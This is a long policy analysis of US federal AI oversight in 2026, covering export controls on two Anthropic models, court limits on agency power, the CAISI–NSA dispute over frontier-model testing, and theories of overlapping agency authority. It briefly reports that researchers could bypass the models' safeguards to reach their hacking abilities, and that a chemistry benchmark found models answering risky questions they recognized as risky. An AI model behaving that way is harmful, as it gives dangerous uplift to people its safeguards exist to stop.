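BIS, part of the Commerce Department, can require a license before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. It can do this through a public rule or a private "is informed" letter telling one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government does not publish the letters, and broader public restrictions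 often follow.

Most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's AI work concerns chips. Its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception in those five countries for qualifying customers headquartered in the US.

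Even here, the agency with the legal power did not act alone. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. A list of only those who hold the licensing power would omit both.

### Standards, policy and the government's own AI

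NIST, OSTP and OMB work on AI across the whole government. NIST writes technical standards and guidance on AI risks. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, also houses CAISI, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. OSTP advises the president and coordinates research. Neither NIST nor OSTP can fine a company or recall a product.

OMB has power over other agencies. It tells them how to use and buy AI, and it reviews their major regulations before publication. In a 2020 memorandum, OMB also told them to consider whether existing rules or private action would be enough before they regulate AI. OMB can therefore hold back a regulator, but it cannot regulate in that agency's place.

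These policies have some effect on private developers through federal purchasing. Under a July 2025 order on "woke AI", agencies must require truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for language models. A developer can decline the contract, although that may be expensive. The government can also press developers hard as a customer. For example, the Defense Department has been trying since February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

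GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 AI requirements for federal agencies as of July 2025, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. For example, agencies must appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The count covers only requirements that apply to or affect the whole government, so it leaves out rules such as the FDA's for devices and doesn't measure how heavily Washington regulates AI companies.

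GAO also listed ten oversight and advisory groups, several with closely related jobs. A Select Committee on AI advises the White House on research priorities, and a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI carries out its work. A separate committee coordinates federal science programs more generally, with OSTP and NIST among its four co-chairs. Some of this layering is sensible, and GAO did not call it duplication. But the government still had no group with legal responsibility for the safety of new models.

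Agencies can fail to meet even the AI requirements that apply to the government itself. In 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about carrying out existing AI rules. By July 2025, the agencies had fully acted on four of them. A later GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found privacy gaps in OMB's guidance to agencies.

Congress would need a fuller list of every federal law that already applies to private AI, but nobody appears to have published one. The House task force on AI recommended such a study in 2024. In February 2026, two Republican leaders of the House Science Committee, Brian Babin and Jay Obernolte, asked GAO to do one. Their letter (House Science Committee, 2026) requests a review of federal and state laws, including older ones that do not mention AI but could apply to it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the review was meant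 to find gaps and overlaps. As of early December, GAO does not seem to have released a report, so members drafting AI bills this year have had to work without an official account of what the law already covers.

### One model in three products

Suppose a developer licenses the same general-purpose model to three companies. One builds it into software that reads chest scans for signs of cancer. Another uses it to rank job applicants, and the third to score loan applicants.

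An AI tool that reads medical scans needs the FDA's permission before it goes on sale. Its maker has to provide evidence about the finished tool for the use stated on its label. The FDA can ask how the underlying model works, but the toolmaker may not know. The legal definition of a device includes components, so the agency could argue that it covers the model too. But the FDA has generally regulated whoever sells the finished device and not the makers of its components.

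If a developer updates the model behind a tool that reads medical scans, the tool may give different results on the same scans. The toolmaker might then need a new clearance from the FDA, unless the agency had already approved a plan for such changes. The FTC can act against misleading advertisements for the tool. Both agencies are concerned with claims that a device does not live up to, but the FDA does most of its work before the device is sold, and the FTC steps in afterwards.

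No federal agency has to approve the hiring tool. If it screens out older applicants or people with disabilities, the EEOC can investigate the employers that use it and sue them. The Justice Department brings some of these lawsuits when the employer is a state or local government. The FTC can take action against the vendor for falsely advertising the tool as free of bias. Whether the vendor is also liable for discrimination is less settled. In a private lawsuit against the software company Workday, a federal judge allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

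The loan scorer falls under the most agencies. If a large bank uses it, both the CFPB and the bank's own regulator can examine how the bank uses it. If a nonbank online lender uses it, the CFPB and the FTC can both enforce the credit discrimination law. The Justice Department can sue either lender over a pattern of discrimination. These powers clearly overlap, and two agencies would duplicate work if they investigated the same lender over the same loans. None of the agencies approves the scorer before a lender starts using it, although a bank examiner may ask to see the bank's own tests.

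Suppose the model itself has a flaw that makes it less reliable for older people. The FDA could refuse the scan reader, the EEOC could sue an employer, and a financial regulator could order a lender to stop using the scorer. Each agency would have dealt with only one product, and a fourth company could still build on the same model, because none of these agencies has clear authority to make the developer fix the model for everyone.

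That may be acceptable for errors that matter only in a particular use. This is partly why some favor relying on existing regulators, since the FDA knows far more about cancer scans than a general AI office would. Relying on them works less well for a model's general ability to hack, because there is no hospital, employer or bank to regulate and the harm could begin as soon as the public gets access.

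### Power over a model's release

The closest thing to federal control over general-purpose models before release used to be a reporting requirement. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results, but it did not make them wait for approval. President Trump rescinded the order before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had finished a rule requiring regular reports.

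Executive Order 14409 was formally weaker because developers could choose whether to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could leave gaps if major developers declined. An analysis in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt to require preclearance without a plausible basis in statute.

Ten days after signing the order, the administration invoked a statute to restrict access to two Anthropic models. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

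Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to reports that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted the models off the market for Americans too. It cites an unnamed official who told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

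On June 26, Commerce relaxed the order to let a set of trusted organizations use Mythos 5. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government had used an export law to keep a commercial model from the general public for more than two weeks.

Lawyers found two main problems with the legal basis for Commerce's license requirement. Commerce cited a rule meant to keep American technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied the requirement to foreigners from every country. It also cited a provision allowing temporary controls on emerging technology. That provision fits a new AI model better, but it still covers only exports, and a user who types a question into a chatbot does not receive the model.

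Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this second problem. Export rules treat it as an export when someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, for example by showing them source code. But the user of an AI model sees only its answers, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. BIS had said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology was not a release. In three earlier opinions, which Mayer Brown notes were still on the bureau's website, it had also taken the view that remote use of software was not an export.

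Commerce could reasonably reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and use the answers to train its own, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access directly. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau does not yet have that power.

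The emergency law that the Treasury uses for sanctions covers some cloud services but exempts informational materials, which might include a model's answers. The Harvard essay concludes that "no single regime squarely supports the directive".

Even a valid export control would be an odd way to regulate model safety. A developer that could reliably identify its users could keep serving Americans, however dangerous the model was. Export law would also do little about a model whose weights were already public. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so controls have to work at an earlier or different point.

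The June letter mattered even to developers it did not legally bind, because they could see what had happened to Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, calls the export controls an "implicit threat" to every later model. OpenAI presented its decision as cooperation and may have had its own reasons for caution. But a request can work much like an order if a company believes it could lose the whole product by refusing.

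In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No federal statute places a general duty on AI developers to report such incidents. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. That concern is compatible with a gap in the law. Congress has passed no statute on model release, so it has given agencies no clear power to stop a dangerous model and developers no deadline for a decision or dedicated route of appeal.

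### Loper Bright and the limits of old statutes

In June 2024 the Supreme Court made it harder for agencies to read new powers into old laws. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* concerned a 1976 fisheries statute that allowed the government to put observers on fishing boats. The Commerce Department interpreted the statute as also allowing it to make herring boat owners pay the observers, which the statute did not clearly say. Under a 1984 precedent, *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can treat the agency's view as useful advice.

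Agencies keep some discretion because Congress can still expressly leave decisions to them, and the ruling does not require judges to redo their technical work. The FDA can therefore judge whether software that reads medical scans is accurate enough to sell. But whether that software counts as a device is a legal question, and courts no longer have to defer to the agency's answer.

Two of these agencies have already lost important cases this way. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, relying on *Loper Bright* to reject the agency's classification of internet service. In March a federal judge in Texas threw out an FDA rule that treated tests developed by individual laboratories as medical devices. A court that rejects that rule may well also hesitate to let the FDA treat a general-purpose model as a device because one customer uses it to read scans.

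The FCC's ruling on cloned voices is also less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing private lawsuits under the 1991 telephone law do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of it. Calling an AI-generated voice "artificial" still seems a natural reading of that law. Reading the Communications Act to authorize a national disclosure standard for AI models would be much harder to justify.

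A licensing system for frontier models would also face the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating models with public weights. An agency that tried to base a general licensing system on the FTC Act or the export laws would probably have trouble with both doctrines.

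Export controls are partly shielded from *Loper Bright*. That decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law. A challenger can still argue that Commerce has exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but such claims are harder to win than an ordinary challenge to a rule. Commerce's reading of its export control powers may therefore be one of the hardest to overturn, even though it is the weakest legal reading discussed here.

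The November chip rule has a stronger legal basis than the June letter, which involved no shipment. The rule restricts remote computing by requiring a license for the physical chips, which are plainly exports when a company ships them abroad. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in federal court on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

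## The 2026 dispute over which agency tests frontier models

In the spring and summer of 2026, Trump administration officials fought over which agency should test frontier models before their release. CAISI, a small unit in the Commerce Department, was already doing this work. But after Anthropic announced a model unusually good at hacking, national security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to take over. No statute settled the question. Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from unnamed officials, so the sequence of events is clearer than the motives.

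### A testing center without a statute

The Commerce Department created CAISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By then Trump had ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the rush of relabeling that the order set off at NASA.

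The center is part of NIST and has modest powers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and is supposed to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The mandate does not settle who leads classified evaluations.

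Because the center has no statute of its own, a commerce secretary can rename, shrink or redirect it without asking Congress. On June 25, the House Science Committee approved a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but the bill has not passed.

The center is also very small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CNN's Gold, in *'It feels like early COVID'*, puts its staff at roughly 30, a third of the British number.

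The center also had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration picked Collin Burns, who had recently worked at Anthropic, and pushed him out after four days. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over just as the center's work became much more contentious.

### Mythos and the May agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to about 40 organizations because of the model's hacking abilities. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the model found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly among its users, even though the department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

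After more than a year of removing constraints on AI, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, held two meetings with technology companies and their trade groups. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models that federal, state and local governments use. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites two unnamed sources for the plan, one of whom said work on it had begun before Mythos.

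On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, made in 2024 and since renegotiated. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements also covered testing after release and joint research. The Commerce Department now had a testing arrangement with each of the leading American developers.

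A few days later, the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. The Next Web reported that CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why. In August, Gold reported that the White House had asked for the removal and told CAISI that the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order. Both accounts could be true if only the center's leaders were told the reason, or if the staff learned it later. The agreements seem to have stayed in effect after the page was removed.

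### The fight over the executive order

By mid-May the disagreement had reached the press. In the *Washington Post* story *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku described Commerce officials and national security aides as sharply split over a bigger role for the intelligence agencies. One person called the dispute a "knife fight". The phrase spread quickly, and The Next Web attributed it to "people involved" rather than to one person.

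The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) proposed a large AI evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. Commerce officials wanted to keep testing in a civilian agency. A third group of aides, closer to industry, worried that any review would slow American companies, so the dispute was also about how much testing there should be.

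Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, and the White House had invited top AI executives. He called off the signing at the last minute, saying he worried that the order would cost the country its lead in AI. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) cites media reports that the investor David Sacks had helped persuade him to call it off. Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March. He reportedly dropped his opposition after the period for government review was cut from 90 days to 30.

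Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days late. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the postponed draft as nearly identical to the signed text, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) says much the same about a draft that leaked on May 22. The delay therefore seems to have changed little except the length of the review.

The Next Web describes a draft that would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The signed order does neither. If that description is correct, an earlier revision removed the most important thing Commerce stood to gain, and nobody has publicly explained the change.

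### What the June order assigned

Executive Order 14409 gives the main jobs to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks. The order, as published on the White House's website, divides the work as follows:

| Task | In charge | Must consult | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives to protect civilian federal networks | CISA | OMB, national security adviser, ONCD | July 2 |
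| Clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | ONCD, NSA, CISA | July 2 |
| Classified tests of models' hacking abilities | Treasury, NSA, CISA | ONCD, president's science adviser, NIST | August 1 |
| Voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA, CISA | ONCD, president's science adviser, NIST | August 1 |
| Deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" | NSA director | ONCD, president's science adviser, CISA, others in the Defense Department | None |

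The order does not mention CAISI. NIST's director must be consulted on the design of the tests, but is not among the officials the NSA director must consult before deciding that a model is covered. This was a clear defeat for Commerce, though ONCD did not get the evaluation center it wanted under the intelligence director either.

The order covers only hacking. CAISI also tests whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and the order assigns that work to no one. The overlap is therefore narrower than the press coverage suggests, but CAISI and the new group could still duplicate each other's hacking tests.

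The order also leaves unclear who gets the final say. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the order does not explain what happens if the 30 days run out before the agencies finish, or if a developer disagrees with their findings. It also doubts that the three agencies can do the job. CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed head, while the Treasury knows a lot about protecting banks but much less about AI. The Brennan Center often criticizes the administration, but those staffing problems are on the public record.

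Ten days after the order, before the classified testing process existed, a different part of the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two models. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The agencies formally responsible for testing had no visible part in the decision to cut off access.

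### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, says that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. Some of the *Journal*'s sources said colleagues believed the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that AI policy was a "whole-of-government effort".

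Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios. In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released on June 26, he argued that published findings help outside researchers and companies that test models themselves. He cited CAISI's finding that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had serious security weaknesses. American businesses could use that information to avoid those models.

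In the letter, Budd praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish "to the extent possible". He did not ask the White House to take testing away from the NSA. The letter is one of the few on-the-record arguments in the dispute, and Budd is a member of the president's party.

CAISI published at least one assessment after the reported instruction, a July 17 evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable model of that kind when it came out, with hacking abilities similar to those of an Anthropic model released in February. The pause may have applied only to American models, or officials may have made an exception. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing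 its research.

Some of the center's work has since come out as a benchmark and draft guidance. In October Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and that Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. Even models that recognized a question as risky usually answered it. On November 24 the center released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22. Guidance on methods is useful to other testers, but it does not include the government's test results for particular American models.

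### Civilian testers or the intelligence agencies

The best argument for CAISI is that testing depends on the cooperation of developers, who do not have to hand over unreleased models. Commerce officials argued that fewer would do so if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and they thought other countries would see such tests as a weapon. Much of the industry told Gold that CAISI was the natural point of contact because of its technical skill and existing agreements, but companies also have their own reasons to prefer an agency that cannot compel them.

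One argument for the intelligence agencies is that a tester can't tell whether a model would give foreign hackers something new without knowing what those hackers can already do, and much of that information is classified. The NSA also has far more practical experience of hacking than a standards institute. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, whereas CAISI can only publish advice.

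People who favored CAISI, however, told Gold that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. Developers need to know what a test found to fix the problem, but the June order leaves it to the agencies to share results "as appropriate". Hospitals and software companies that want to prepare for a new model are even less likely to see them.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Gold an example that supports both sides. He said that only the government can properly measure whether a model contains classified information and might leak it, and he called CAISI essential for such tests. But CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it could hardly run that test without help from an agency that holds that information.

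Administration officials told Gold that several agencies should share the work because AI affects so many industries. That is sensible in principle, and the NSA was already working with CAISI. But agencies need to talk to each other to share work, and Gold's sources said the White House had told CAISI to stay out of interagency meetings. The *Journal*, however, had reported in June that CAISI was expected to keep working with other agencies. If Gold's account is right, the arrangement was worse than ordinary overlap, because CAISI had the agreements with developers but was absent when the other agencies met.

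### What the dispute delayed

The clearest delay was the twelve days between the canceled signing and the order, though the industry-friendly aides caused more of it than the agencies did. A more serious problem was that the government had no settled process in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. The August 1 deadline for the testing framework passed, and companies were still confused that month about which models the framework covered.

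The center's work also suffered, though it is hard to say how much. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies, and NDTV described CAISI as sidelined from some of the administration's biggest AI decisions. Fall resigned that month after three months in the job (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). NIST's head has since also served as acting director. In August Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, wrote to the commerce secretary about the vacancy. These events do not prove that Fall left because of the dispute.

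The anonymous accounts cannot show whether any dangerous model got less testing than it would have otherwise, because CAISI may have kept evaluating models privately and the NSA's results are secret. The sources also had an interest in the outcome, and officials who won the argument over testing will probably describe the result more favorably than those who lost. Several of the news stories repeat one another, so ten articles about the dispute may rest on a handful of people.

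Official documents might answer some of these questions, but the White House has not released them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records on the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. At the end of October, ONCD still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

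### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other officials named were Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

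Accounts differ on who leads the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, treats all four as leaders, while Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says Clayton and Ferguson are in charge. Ruberry also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks as members. Neither account lists anyone from the Commerce Department, though they may be incomplete.

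The Force has until around the end of January 2027, 120 days in all, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). This would build on the voluntary accord that six frontier developers reached with the White House in September. The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep to the accord.

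As Stan notes, the Force has no statutory authority. It can settle disputes between agencies as long as the president backs it, but it cannot give any of them new power over developers. Clayton's appointment gives the intelligence side the lead in coordination, five months after ONCD proposed putting model testing under the same office. No one has announced that the Force will run tests itself.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, which the story does not name. The center is still formally part of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the center might gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

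## Whether overlapping authority does harm or good

Political scientists and legal scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether giving two agencies the same job is wasteful. The dispute over testing frontier models raised the same question, because the NSA and CAISI could both run the same hacking tests on the same model. Such arrangements are common. *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* cites a 2016 count by Farhang and Yaver, which found that the average law gives power to almost three executive agencies.

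### Redundancy as insurance

The classic defense of overlap is a 1969 article by the political scientist Martin Landau. It opens with a flight that landed safely despite a rudder problem because the pilot could compensate with other features of the plane. Engineers build this kind of redundancy into airliners, and Landau thought public agencies needed it too.

Landau assumes that every agency will sometimes fail, in ways nobody can fully predict. If only one agency does a job, its mistakes may go undetected. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he writes that in an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts," error "could not be detected". A second agency may notice what the first missed, as long as the two do not fail for the same reasons.

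If one reviewer misses 20% of faulty products, a second who is equally good and works independently will miss 20% of the ones the first missed, so together they miss 4%. Adding the second reviewer doubles spending on review and cuts the number of misses by four-fifths.

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, use offshore oil rigs as an example. If the Interior Department's ocean energy bureau is lax about safety on a rig, a Coast Guard inspection may still find the problem.

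The 4% figure depends heavily on the reviewers being independent. If both use the same test, and that test cannot detect half of the faults each reviewer misses, the pair misses about 11%. Two agencies would have this problem if they tested an AI model with the same benchmark or relied on the same report from its developer.

Jonathan Bendor, who studied urban transit agencies in *Parallel Systems* (1985), added competition to the case for overlap. When an agency has no rival, its political superiors have little to check its cost estimates against. If a rival agency offers another plan, the superiors can compare the two, and each agency has a reason to point out the weaknesses in the other's plan.

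Landau also warned against settling on one procedure before anyone knows what works. He wrote that if managers do this to save money, any economy they achieve "will be false". This is a good argument for having more than one tester of frontier models for now, because the government's guidance on measuring what a model adds to a person's abilities is still a draft.

### Agencies that rely on each other

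Officials might work less hard when other agencies share their task. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticizes earlier work for treating what agencies do as fixed. His model uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. A political superior decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and each agency then decides how hard to work or what policy to pursue.

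Finding a fault takes effort, and everyone benefits no matter which agency finds it, so each agency is tempted to leave the work to the other. If two reviewers relax until each misses half of all faults, together they miss 25%, which is worse than the 20% that one careful reviewer would have missed. Each reviewer's miss rate can rise from 20% to about 45% before the pair does worse than one careful reviewer, but at that point the government is paying for two reviews that catch no more faults than one careful review would.

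Ting concluded that redundancy can also help a superior whose goals differ from those of the agencies, because a second agency gives the superior another chance to get the result it wants. Redundancy helps less if one agency already has goals similar to the superior's.

Agencies may also leave a shared power unused. William Buzbee, a law professor, described this in a 2003 article on what he called the "regulatory commons". When several bodies could deal with a problem but none has the main responsibility, one that acts bears the burden and the industry's anger, and may have to share the credit, while those that do nothing can blame the others. Buzbee's examples included urban sprawl, which many levels of government could address but few do. Freeman and Rossi cite a later argument that when Congress gives agencies duplicate powers, they most often abdicate.

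Buzbee's theory assumes that agencies will pass up power, though bureaucrats are usually thought to seek more of it. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, finds only mixed evidence for that usual view. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the Supreme Court that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, but the Court disagreed in 2007. The FDA denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco. An agency may prefer to stay out of a field that is controversial or would bring it into conflict with other agencies.

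When an agency doesn't use a power it has, the problem looks to the public just like a gap in the law, but fixing it may not require new legal power. If each agency is waiting for another to act, Congress or the president may only need to make one of them responsible.

### When every agency must agree

Two reviewers catch more faults than one only if either can block a product. But that rule also makes it easier to block a good product by mistake. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 10% of good products, and their mistakes are independent, then 90% of 90%, or 81%, of good products pass both reviews and the other 19% are kept off the market.

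The table compares several arrangements. In each, a reviewer wrongly blocks 10% of good products, and the reviewers make those mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Faulty products that pass | Good products blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two careful reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Two with a shared blind spot, both must approve | 11% | 19% |
| Two relaxed reviewers, both must approve | 25% | 19% |
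| Two careful reviewers, either can approve | 36% | 1% |

A company would prefer the last arrangement because it can take a rejected product to the other reviewer. Something similar has happened in banking, where a bank can influence which federal regulator it gets by choosing its charter.

Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends on how often products are faulty and how much harm a fault does. If 100 of 10,000 products are faulty, for example, adding a second careful reviewer stops 16 more faulty ones but also blocks 891 more good ones. The second review is worthwhile only if missing a fault is at least 56 times as bad as wrongly blocking a good product. That might be true for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is very unlikely for one that sometimes recommends a bad restaurant.

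Each additional approval a project needs makes it more likely that a good project will be blocked. Freeman and Rossi point to power lines across federal land, which may need permission from many regulators and land managers. If five reviewers each independently block 10% of good projects, a good project has a 41% chance of being stopped.

In practice, agencies usually ask for changes or take longer instead of refusing outright, so the harm from overlapping authority is often delay and paperwork. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and found that contractors' compliance costs rose nonlinearly with bureaucratic redundancy. The American government is very different from China's, but AI developers in the United States also have to answer each official who asks.

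### Why Congress creates overlap on purpose

Gersen explains why Congress may want to keep overlapping authority. When legislators delegate a decision, the agency knows more than they do and may want something different. They can partly control the agency through its design and their choice of which other agencies share its field. An agency with a rival in its field has more reason to gather information and stay close to what Congress wants, because Congress can give the next task to the rival.

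Legislators have other goals too, such as getting credit, avoiding blame and keeping a future Congress from undoing their work. A design that looks inefficient may serve one of these goals well.

Congress sometimes specifies in detail how agencies will share authority under a statute. *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen, 2014) examines the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, and discusses schemes including "either-or enforcement" and "mother-may-I". As the names suggest, either of two agencies may bring a case under the first, and an agency must ask another before acting under the second.

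Freeman and Rossi describe how overlap can also result from a bargain. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president disagree about car emissions. The EPA alone would set stricter limits than they could all accept, while the highway safety agency alone would be too lenient with established carmakers. If the two agencies share authority, they will probably settle on limits somewhere in between, which the House, the Senate and the president may all prefer to doing nothing.

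Committees have a more selfish reason to divide authority, since each wants the agencies it oversees to get part of any new program. During the 2009 debate on a climate bill, the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that the Agriculture Department, not the EPA, certify farmers' emissions reductions. The AI bills that give model testing to the Energy Department or Homeland Security could lead to similar bargaining.

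Some overlap is accidental. Over decades, Congress adds new duties to old ones and courts reinterpret statutes. Freeman and Rossi note that the result may be something "no one would vote for again", even if a majority voted for every part of it. Most of the overlap in AI is probably accidental, because the main statutes are older than the technology. But accidental overlap can be as hard to remove as deliberate overlap, because the committees and agencies involved will defend their share of authority, and so will the companies and groups that have learned to work with them.

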